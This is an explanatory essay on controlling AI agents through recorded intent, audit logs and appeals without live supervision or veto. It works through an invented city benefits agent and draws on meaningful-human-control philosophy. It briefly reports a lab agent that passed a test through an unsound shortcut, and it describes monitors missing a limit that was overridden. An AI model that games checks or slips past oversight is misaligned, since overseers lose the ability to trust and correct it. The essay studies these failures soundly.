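# Keeping human control of AI through records of intent and reasons, without supervision or veto

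## What is control without supervision or veto, and why is it sought?

Control without supervision or veto is a way of governing an AI system in which people write down beforehand what the system is for and why, then afterwards reconstruct what it did and correct it where it went wrong. Nobody watches each action or can block one. The idea mainly concerns AI agents, which take a goal from a user, break it into steps and carry them out through other software. An agent can send letters, change files or move money without asking each time. The arrangement has no agreed name, and its parts come from software design, auditing, public law and philosophy, where writers on meaningful human control ask when people remain morally responsible for what a machine does.

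Supervision means that a person watches or reviews the system's actions as they happen. A veto is the power to block an action before it takes effect, or to stop the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) summarises it as requiring that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system. Either power can exist without the other, as when an official can follow an agent's work on a screen but can't halt it, or has a stop button but no way of knowing when to press it.

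### The record, the audit and the challenge

A hypothetical city lets an AI agent recover overpaid housing benefit. The agent compares what tenants declared with payroll and tax records, works out the overpayment, writes to the tenant and deducts the sum from later payments. It handles 4,000 cases a month. If an official spent six minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take 400 hours a month, about the work of two and a half full-time staff. Six minutes is also hardly enough to recheck a year of somebody's earnings. The city could hire the staff, or it could review no case in advance and rely on auditability, contestability and a record of intent.

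A record of intent is a dated, attributed statement of what the system should achieve, within what limits and on whose authority. In the city's record, the head of the benefits office might authorise the agent to recover money that tenants received in error, but forbid deductions that would leave a household unable to pay its rent. The rationale consists of the reasons people gave for the aim and the limits. One reason for the limit on deductions might be that an eviction would leave the family without its home and cost the city more than the debt.

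The closest published proposal is *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). It describes a "normative agenda", a set of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions that the person in charge fixes before the agent starts. (Escalation means that the system stops and passes a case to a named person for decision.) Afterwards the person in charge inspects the system's logs and justifications and revises the agenda for the next round. The proposal borrows from ordinary management, where a manager sets goals, leaves a subordinate to work and then assesses the result. But a human subordinate also learns the manager's wider purposes through training and conversation, and the manager can ask whether they have understood. These methods are not dependable with an agent, so the written agenda has to include the wider purposes. The paper presents this approach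 as a complement to live intervention, so a scheme with no veto at all goes further than the paper does.

A system is auditable if its properties and records let an outsider establish what it did and on what basis. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes auditability from the audit itself, since a system may be auditable before anyone has audited it, and an auditor may find that nobody kept the necessary records. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, the software tools the agent called and their settings, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces, including rejected plans. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to work, should protect the log so that any tampering shows. The document lets only "authorised parties" reconstruct what the agent did, which may well exclude a tenant facing a deduction.

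Contestability means that people can challenge what a system did, and that a successful challenge changes the outcome or the system. The practical test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. The right to challenge must extend beyond the agent's users. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that affected people may neither operate the system nor have delegated anything to it, so they need separate channels for notice, contestation and remedy.

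These elements depend on one another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* ties contestability to a system's audit layer rather than to the layer that enforces its permissions. In the city's case, a log of the figures behind a deduction helps a tenant dispute it, whereas software that blocks forbidden deductions is no help once it has let that deduction through. The auditor also needs a statement of intent, because even a complete log shows only what the agent did, not whether it did what the city wanted.

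### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe a person's role in an automated process by their position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three positions, each with its own weakness.

| Position | What the person does | Main weakness | In the invented city |
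|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | Slow, and under volume approval turns into rubber-stamping | An official signs off all 4,000 demands |
| On the loop | Monitors, and intervenes in exceptions | Depends on vigilance, which decays | An official watches a screen for cases that look odd |
| Over the loop | Sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance | Harm to individuals comes to light late | The council sets the policy and reads a monthly report |

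Control through records and challenges is closest to the third position. A monthly total doesn't show that the agent confused one tenant with somebody of the same name. Over-the-loop review therefore needs a record of actions, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. Individual challenges also matter because they reveal single cases like this one.

People use these terms loosely, however. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) uses both "over the loop" and "on the loop" for a monitoring role with the ability to take over. Under the definitions in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, humans are "out of the loop" if no person can override the system. That would include the invented city's agent, along with the framework's own example of a shop that recommends products to customers. Under the framework, the choice among these positions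 depends mainly on the probability and severity of harm. A footnote adds other factors, including whether the harm is reversible and whether individuals can obtain recourse.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, distinguishes more sharply between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. According to the summary in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process yields no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process runs without them but they can prevent, modify or override its output. The correction may come late, through periodic review, or early, when a person sets limits before the system operates. The invented council would then be on the loop before and after each case, but not during it.

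### Control or oversight

Whether any of this deserves the name "control" is itself in dispute. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how management research and AI policy use the words "control" and "oversight", found them muddled, and proposed a division. Control acts beforehand or in real time, belongs to the running of the system and aims to prevent failures. Oversight acts after the event or sets policy, and it serves to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. (They call the two together "supervision", a much wider sense than watching actions as they happen.)

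In this usage, limits that programmers write into code count as control even when no person is present. Manheim and Homewood give the example of automated fuel injection in cars, which works too fast for anyone to follow. A hard cap on monthly deductions in the city's software would also qualify, but the council's written reasons would count only if something turned them into limits on what the agent does. Reading logs after the fact and appealing to a human reviewer are both forms of oversight. Much of a scheme of records and challenges is therefore oversight in their terms, and they write that passive methods of this kind may fulfil a management duty but are "insufficient for preventing loss of control of AI systems".

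They allow that correcting an error afterwards can be good enough where somebody can detect it and reverse it at acceptable cost, as when a bank catches a fraudulent payment in time to undo it. The city can refund a wrongful deduction, but it can't as easily restore a tenancy lost because of one. Coded limits can suffice without a person only if designers formalise every relevant situation in which the limits must hold. Designers do this routinely for a fuel pump, but it looks doubtful that they could do it for a term like "hardship".

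Baum and colleagues would disagree with part of this, because they think a person who sets the agenda and revises it after inspection still causally influences the system by shaping the conditions under which it acts. Philosophers who judge control by whether a system responds to people's reasons, and whether somebody remains answerable for it, can also be more willing to call this control. The disagreement is partly about the word "control", but there is also a practical difference. An official with a veto can stop a wrong letter before it is sent, while a tenant with a right of appeal can get it withdrawn afterwards, and the council can then make the next wrong letter less likely.

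### Why people look for an alternative

One reason to seek control without supervision or veto is that close review cancels the benefit of delegating. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she is back to making individual decisions. If she reviews only overall patterns, the agent keeps its autonomy, but she sees too little detail to tell whether it respected her commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential.

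The other part is evidence that human review, where institutions do require it, can exist in name only. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns of operators who are "formally involved but functionally unable to monitor" a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but heavy workloads, limited training and a lack of guidelines held them back. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

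Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS dates to 2016–2019, is closer to the invented city. It compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person nominally decides but in effect accepts the system's output. The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate mistaken assumptions, so they don't show how often oversight fails. It still regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because a person can intervene before the output takes effect. It asks organisations to give reviewers the time and authority they need, and does not conclude that live review should end.

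Better working conditions may not be enough if the work itself wears people down, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue it does in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An agent produces plans, tool choices and stated reasoning faster than anybody can read them. Its user approves prompt after prompt and stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Over time, the user also does less of the underlying work and loses the skill needed to spot mistakes. This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that a feedback loop could form. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers' approvals may train agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

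Their paper is a position paper. Its evidence on lost skills includes early studies and self-reports, and the feedback loop is a risk they infer that has not yet been measured. Their remedies aim to keep human reviewers effective through breaks, rotation between tasks and deliberate errors planted in the agent's output to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Richer logs would help, they argue, but would not solve the problem, because using them draws on the same capacities that reliance on agents erodes. That objection also applies to the invented city's auditors, since people who have never worked through a benefit claim by hand will struggle to judge an agent's handling of one.

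Still, a record can expose errors that a check of results would miss. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists set a task, run the agent and then examine its outputs and logs, without watching it continuously. One task was to measure, from video data, how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory normally computes an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent instead used a single heavily labelled fly as a proxy for all of them. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and the test marked it correct. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its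 answer.

This is one incident in one laboratory, but this type of error matters for the choice between approval and records. An official who approved each of the city's demands by checking only the final sum would not notice that an agent had reached the right sum by a method bound to fail on the next tenant.

Reviewing the run takes time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. If the city's agent logged as much for each case, its auditors would face about 29 million words a month. Keeping records saves the city its 400 hours only if auditors read a small share of the records, such as a sample and the cases that tenants dispute, and can find what they need quickly. Passi and Singh found that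 users often cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint, even when the information is available.

They do not want to abandon live oversight either. They argue that overseers must understand the system, see what it does, control its behaviour and intervene in time, and that builders and deployers should share the work that now falls on the user. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures that others helped cause. One of their recommendations applies directly to a city that gives up the veto. Deployers should adopt a system only if they secure access to incident logs, a right to independent assessment and rules on how long records are kept. If a city first asks its supplier for the log after a wrongful eviction, the supplier may already have deleted it.

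## Can people control a system they neither watch nor can stop?

By Manheim and Homewood's definitions, someone who only reads logs and hears appeals exercises oversight, not control. Philosophers of moral responsibility instead ask how a person must be connected to an event to be answerable for it, and the person may not need to be present when it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built an influential theory of control on this basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

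They started from the dispute over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats and campaigners widely agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", control that keeps people morally responsible for what a system does, but had no detailed theory of what this involved. Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee such control, because that person may only push a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even somebody who makes a real difference to the outcome may lack it if they misunderstand what the system can do.

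### Guidance control

The theory adapts an idea that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998 to explain when people are responsible for everyday actions. It belongs to the compatibilist tradition, which holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. Someone who believes that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape causation may conclude that handing a decision to a machine ends anyone's responsibility for it. A compatibilist can instead accept the machine as one more causal step between a person and a result.

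For Fischer and Ravizza, a person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason and act on it. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees somebody in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to go, but his phobia makes it extremely hard to leave the house, so the mechanism behind his staying indoors fails the test. The test concerns what the mechanism is like, so the circumstances it covers may never arise and the person need not have the power to bring them about, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

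A mechanism is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may therefore react morally to them. Somebody who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for the coin and can't blame it afterwards. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that someone else put there.

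Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a single person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. They draw on philosophers who hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. If the invented city's benefits agent is part of how the city decides, it makes sense to ask whether the whole arrangement responds to the city's reasons. A reader who sees the agent as a separate actor will find the rest of the theory less convincing.

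### Tracking and tracing

To say more exactly what responding to reasons means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They imagine a viewer who watches Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, leaves to get coffee and returns in time to see Federer win match point. In fact rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later he wins this year's match too. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires two subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would happen if things were different:

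- If the proposition were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the proposition were true, the person would believe it.

Tracking applies the same kind of test to a system's behaviour. The system must respond to the relevant facts. A weapon, for example, must register children at a target if and only if they are there. The system must also respond to the relevant human reasons, and change its behaviour if those reasons change in a morally relevant way.

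Good results are not enough. A classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs might sort new pictures without error just because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the animals themselves, it would have to get both right against many different backgrounds. The city's agent could fail in the same way. It might spare every household that couldn't afford a deduction just because it goes easy on the districts where most poor tenants live. Such an agent would still take a deduction from a poor tenant in a wealthy street. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't demand perfection, and they allow that probabilistic systems can qualify, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

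Tracing concerns the people behind the system. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of responsible action at that moment, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive later. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases with many people and a machine. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for it.

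A system can easily fall short of this. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Everyone acts in good faith, but no one has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

### Control without an operator

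Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. The system must track human reasons, but these may belong to designers, programmers, policy-makers or legislators, and responsibility may be traced to any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that morally relevant control doesn't require closeness in space or time.

They do not conclude that autonomous systems can generally do without operators. They discuss Roorda's argument that NATO's existing targeting procedures could keep autonomous weapons under control with nobody involved in the attack itself. They accept this in principle but doubt that commanders could meet the tracing condition in practice. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular battle and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They also think that the robotic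 weapons of 2018 were unlikely to track the distinctions that the laws of war require.

People can improve control by simplifying the system's surroundings as well as by improving the system. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. The city could similarly restrict its agent to tenants with one employer and a steady wage.

This kind of control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander might use a weapon they know cannot comply with the laws of war, to gain a military advantage from an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, since it serves the commander's reasons and the commander is plainly culpable. Similarly, a council that wanted its money back and did not care who lost their home could have excellent control of its agent.

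### Near reasons, far reasons and good reasons

People usually have several reasons for the same action, and a system may respond to some but not others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. When a car steers right, the nearest reason is the driver's intention to turn. The plan to get home is further away, and the traffic laws and the values behind them are further still. Far reasons tend to be more complex and to take effect through nearer ones.

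Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The car responded to near reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But it could not act on his intention to arrive safely, because it hadn't detected the lorry and had no way to slow down and pull over when he failed to respond to its warnings. They infer that more automation can mean more human control, if it makes a system responsive to reasons it would otherwise miss.

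They also sketch two rules for resolving conflicts between reasons. The system responds to a reason close to the action only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and it follows the nearest of the reasons that remain. In one of their stories, John comes upon a road accident and would rather drive on. His car disables the pedals and steering, pulls over and calls for help, because the legal duty to rescue is further from the action than his wish to get home. John has lost the veto over his own car, but on this theory the car is responding to human reasons, those of the society that made the law. They don't insist on this ordering, and they say that other rules could favour the driver's freedom. The two rules don't resolve conflicts between equally distant reasons.

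A record of intent mostly contains far reasons. In the invented city, an official might want the agent to recover debts faster before the financial year ends, but under the two rules, the limit that protects tenants' rent would take priority. However, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also warn against saying that people are in control when they hold "very loose reins", meaning that their general plans take effect through processes they don't really understand. Their warning applies to a council that writes down broad aims but knows little about how the agent carries them out.

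Veluwenkamp (2022) pointed out that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts, which many philosophers analyse as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Veluwenkamp's example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Other writers on meaningful human control, including Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

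Veluwenkamp argues from guidance control that systems should track normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she craves the drug and believes it will satisfy the craving. She lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If the theory of meaningful human control is plausible because of cases like hers, it must also be about good reasons.

This makes it harder to say whose control a system is under. Classical utilitarians, among others, hold that a moral reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If they are right, the fact that a deduction would make a family homeless is as much a reason for the programmer as for the head of the benefits office. Showing that the agent responded to it would not establish which of them was responsible. A defender of the theory could reject this view of morality, or could return to motivating reasons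 and give up the support the theory gets from guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking only to test the system's behaviour.

### Design requirements

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could build. They proposed four properties, which the invented city might try to achieve as follows.

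| Property | What it requires | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operating domain | People define where the system can and ought to act, and it stays within those limits | The agent handles only tenants with one employer and a steady wage |
| Compatible representations | People and the system have matching pictures of the task, each other's limits and the relevant reasons, and update them | Staff revise the limits when the reasons change and check that the agent applies the revision |
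| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | The head of benefits can change the agent's instructions and understands the effect |
| Explicit links | Others can connect the system's actions to people who were aware of their responsibility | A log connects each deduction to the decisions that permitted it |

Of the four properties, ability and authority is the hardest to reconcile with giving up the veto. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation, for example by intervening to correct it, setting new goals or delegating parts of the task. The city has given up intervention in individual cases but can keep the power to set new goals. It can't give up ability and authority entirely, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe that a system completely lacking even one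 of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. Having all four doesn't guarantee control either.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and derived nine principles. The one closest to revising a record of intent is "distal updating", in which people removed from the system, such as designers or regulators, evaluate it and then change its design or people's role in it. In "proximal updating", by contrast, the user or the system itself learns from experience. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder than tracing to capture in his framework, because people must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system.

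These requirements rest more on argument than on trials. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their properties by brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated them with hypothetical cases of a car and a hiring system. The theory, Veluwenkamp's criticism and both sets of requirements all come from Delft University of Technology, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

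### What a record adds

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to log all relevant decisions about design, use and policy, so that an investigator can start from a bad outcome and find the decisions that led to it. They acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. A record of intent covers some of these decisions. If a deduction leads to an eviction, the investigator can see that the head of the benefits office authorised the agent, on what date and within what limits.

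Her name on the record doesn't mean she meets the tracing condition. She may have signed a draft from the supplier without learning how the agent estimates a tenant's income. She knows people will hold her responsible for a system she doesn't understand. The supplier's engineers do understand it, but they assume the city will answer for it. This is the same gap as between programmers and commanders, and a tidy record could make it harder to notice.

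Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a doctoral dissertation also from Delft, argues that tracing an outcome to the responsible person requires norms about who ought to answer for what, as well as facts about who caused the outcome and who knew what. The city could settle some of this in advance by using its record to assign the duty to a particular official, but if she has no authority over the agent, the record only makes her easier to blame.

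The record gives auditors a standard for testing tracking. They can give the agent pairs of invented cases that differ only in the tenant's rent, and check whether the deduction changes as the recorded limit requires. They can also change the limit in a test copy of the system and check whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. The auditors may well find that the agent doesn't follow the limit, because recording a limit does not make the agent obey it.

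Veluwenkamp's distinction also applies to the rationale. Officials record at best their motivating reasons there, and those may be wrong. Suppose the city limited deductions partly because it believed that an eviction always costs it more than the debt. If that is false for some households, an agent that follows the recorded reason perfectly repeats the city's mistake. Somebody therefore has to check whether the recorded reasons are correct, as well as whether the agent follows them. Kuilman doubts that designers can ever know all the relevant reasons, and looks to contestation to find the ones they missed.

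The record can also stop matching its author's reasons. Suppose the head of the benefits office authorises the agent in January, with a limit that protects rent. In early March she reads about families who kept their homes but couldn't heat them, and decides that deductions should leave money for heating too. She tells her colleagues, but nobody amends the record, so the agent now tracks the text instead of her current reasons. If the city reviews the record only once a year, the agent will handle about 40,000 more cases on terms she has given up, and an auditor who compares its actions with the record will find nothing wrong.

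Whether this is a loss depends partly on why she changed her mind. If she learned something true about heating costs, the good reasons already existed in January and the record left them out. If she had instead given in to a colleague who wanted more money recovered, an agent that followed the old text would have stayed closer to the good reasons. People write rules down partly to protect them from such changes of mind.

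It also depends on whose reasons count. If the whole council adopted the record by a vote, the policy in it is further from the action than one official's opinion. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, the agent should keep to the policy until the council changes it. The agent then tracks the council through the text, as long as the council still holds the views it wrote down.

Delay alone need not break the connection between a person's reasons and a system's behavior. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a vehicle on Mars that obeys somebody on Earth about 14 minutes late and still responds to that person's nearest reasons. A record that staff amend within a week of a decision works the same way, but more slowly. If nobody has the job of amending the record, no signal is on its way to the agent.

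### Agreement or control

A critic could accept all this and still deny that it amounts to control. If a system responds to a person's reasons but the person has no power to change it, the critic says, the two merely agree. The tracking condition already excludes simple agreement, because an agent that happened to share the official's view would not change its conduct when she changed her mind. But suppose the agent reads the same reports on household budgets as she does and revises its conduct whenever she revises her opinion. Its conduct would match her opinion in many different circumstances, yet she would have no influence on it, and it would behave the same way if the city locked her out of the building. Veluwenkamp's reading makes the problem worse, since a system that tracked good reasons directly would not need anybody's opinion.

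Fischer and Ravizza could say that a person need not have the power to bring about the alternative circumstances, because the mechanism they were testing was part of the person. But software on a supplier's servers can respond to reasons without the official doing anything. The drunk driver example doesn't help the theory either. We hold the driver responsible because of an earlier choice, but by the time of the crash the driver had lost control. If tracing only leads back to a past decision, it provides accountability after the event but doesn't show that anyone had control during it.

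The best reply is that tracking and tracing must both hold, and that tracing requires more than a past decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes". An official whom the city has locked out cannot take such steps. Calvert's distal updating and the requirement of ability and authority show that, when nobody has a veto, the steps might be changing the instructions or the design between one set of cases and the next. The agent then follows the official's reasons because she put them into the record and the record affects what it does.

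On this reply, control still requires a power to change the system, but that power need not apply to every action before it takes effect. The head of the benefits office cannot stop Tuesday's deduction, but she can decide what the agent will do from next week. Her power differs from a veto in degree. If her amendments took effect at once and could forbid all deductions, she would in effect have a stop button.

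The reply works only if the power to amend is real. Kuilman warns that widely used technology becomes entrenched as institutions and policies form around it and people get used to it as the standard. By the time the head of the benefits office wants to protect money for heating, the city may have let go the staff who could calculate deductions by hand, and the supplier may refuse to make the change. Her name would still be on the record, but by the theory's standard she would have lost control of the agent, even if she would have approved every deduction it made.

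## What must a record of intent and reasons contain?

An official who wants to amend a record of intent needs to know which of its sentences are orders, which are reasons for those orders and which are beliefs about the world. If the head of the benefits office learns that evictions cost the city less than she thought, she should correct the belief and then ask whether the limit on deductions still makes sense. She can't do this if the record is a single paragraph of general aims that doesn't separate orders, reasons and beliefs.

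### The Intent object

The most explicit specification comes from Haryanto (2026), in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a position paper about agents in fields such as finance, medicine and local government. Haryanto proposes an "Intent", a mandate that an accountable person or institution writes for an agent. It has five parts:

- The human context is a plain-language statement of the goal and the interest to protect, such as keeping a company solvent while looking after its employees.
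- Symbolic constraints are conditions that software can test exactly, for example that the company must keep enough cash for six months.
- Semantic guidance covers borderline cases. It might forbid the agent to rely on optimistic forecasts when money is short.
- An expiry date ends the mandate.
- The escalation authority is a named person who takes responsibility for cases outside the mandate.

People can revoke or replace an Intent, but the agent can't create, change or revoke one.

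Software can check a number the same way every time, whereas "looking after employees" needs interpretation. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its proposed format for the rules a website sets for visiting agents. A site owner can forbid agents to use a particular part of a page, but must write a ban on unsolicited messages in ordinary language, because that ban doesn't correspond to any one part.

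An exact limit can still be worthless. Haryanto imagines somebody requiring a company to keep at least 45 minutes' worth of cash. With $10,000 in the bank, the agent could propose hiring 50 engineers at $200,000 a year each. The money would last just under nine hours, so the proposal would satisfy the constraint. Semantic guidance might catch this, but Haryanto concedes that the design can't prevent somebody from deliberately writing a bad mandate, and that no language captures everything people intend.

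Critics may say that this only replaces the problem of making a model behave well with that of writing perfect Intents. Haryanto replies that people should decide policy, and that a written mandate at least shows who decided what. This is a fair answer about responsibility, but it doesn't make Intents any easier to write. Nobody has tested how well officials would write them, since Haryanto has only described the design, not built it.

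The Intent also has no separate place for reasons. Its human context includes the goal, but not why somebody chose six months of cash instead of three, or which facts that choice depended on. In Haryanto's design, the system links each proposed action to the evidence for it, and the action loses its approval if the evidence changes. The limit itself has no such link, so if the facts behind it change, the agent continues to apply it until somebody notices or the Intent expires. A fuller record would add the reasons, the factual assumptions and a rule about who may amend it.

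### Whose intent belongs in the record

Different people may want different things from the same agent. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) identifies three trusted sources of intent. Organisational intent covers the policies and legal duties of the body that uses the agent. Role intent covers the responsibilities and limits of the agent's job. Developer intent is the purpose its builders put into its instructions, tools and workflows. Organisational intent ranks first, followed by role intent and then developer intent. A lower source can fill gaps a higher one leaves, but it can't permit what a higher one forbids.

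In the invented city, the council's debt policy would come first, then the duties of the recovery team, then the supplier's configuration. Suppose the supplier earns a share of what the agent collects and has configured it to collect as much as possible. If the city copied its record from that configuration, an agent that took a tenant's whole benefit would fully comply with the record.

Copty and colleagues compare the user's request with the trusted sources rather than including it among them, because it may be mistaken, malicious or outside the agent's job. If a caseworker typed "clear the backlog by Friday and ignore the limit" and her request counted as part of the record, she would have changed the council's policy with one sentence. AlignmentCheck, the monitoring software that Copty and colleagues used for comparison, treats the user's original request as the authorised aim, so it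 might well not flag the agent for ignoring the limit at her request.

The tenant isn't one of the trusted sources either. Her interest in keeping her home counts only if the council, the benefits office or the supplier writes it down. This is a good reason to state the protected interest separately from the aim, which here is to get the city's money back.

Copty and colleagues also found that the record's organisation matters. They used a language model to turn each agent's policies and configuration into an "Intent Profile" with five headings: purpose, functions, tools, data and boundaries. Another model then sorted 887 requests to 35 invented agents into legitimate requests, requests outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse and attacks. Its performance was measured by macro-F1, which averages scores across the four categories and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The model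 scored 43% when it was given only the request and related messages, and 45% when it also had the original policies and configuration. It scored 79% when the profile replaced those documents.

Most of the information was also in the original documents, so the headings seem to have made it usable. But the policies in this test were short synthetic summaries, and a real council's rules are likely to be spread over many documents. The profile also has no authority of its own. If the model that writes it leaves out a limit, the council's policy still applies, so an auditor has to be able to find the original policy.

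### The cost of writing reasons down

Engineers have tried for more than half a century to record the reasons for their designs, a practice called design rationale. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, in which planners record a question, the possible answers, and the arguments for and against each answer. Design-space analysis came later, and its notation sets out the main questions, the options for answering them, and the criteria for choosing among those options. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) adapts this notation for work with coding agents. For the city, one question would be how much the agent may deduct each month. The options might be a flat £50, 10% of income or 20% of income, and the criteria might include the speed of recovery and the risk that tenants fall behind with their rent.

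Architecture decision records, which the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in 2011, are shorter. Each covers one decision and gives its context, status and consequences. A team that changes its mind writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, so later readers can follow the history of the decision.

All three methods can preserve the options that people considered and rejected, which the Intent leaves out. *Lore* (2026) proposes keeping this information in the notes that programmers attach to code changes. It uses the term "Decision Shadow" for what usually gets lost, including the alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them and the known weaknesses of the choice. An official who wants to raise a limit on deductions to 20% would benefit from knowing that her predecessor had considered and rejected that figure.

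The person who writes a record does the work now, but somebody else may get the benefit years later. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier research, that decision records are rare in open-source projects. A study of 395 developers found that documents describing a system's structure were mostly incomplete, informal and out of date, and that developers seldom checked software against them. In one industrial study, teams had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months, and architects often changed the model of the system instead of the code. A city could likewise amend its record to fit whatever the agent already does.

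When people write something down about a change, they tend to record its aim rather than the reason for it. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) examined 63 code changes in five projects. The notes attached to these changes held 46.6% of the sentences about what a change was meant to accomplish, but only 16.3% of the sentences about why it was needed. Most of the sentences about need were in discussion threads elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) found a similar pattern in 277 notes on changes to "skills", reusable sets of instructions for agents. Of these notes, 76.2% gave an objective and 15.2% gave the need behind it. If the city's form has one box for "purpose", officials will probably fill it with aims, so the form needs a separate box for reasons.

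### What programmers write for their agents

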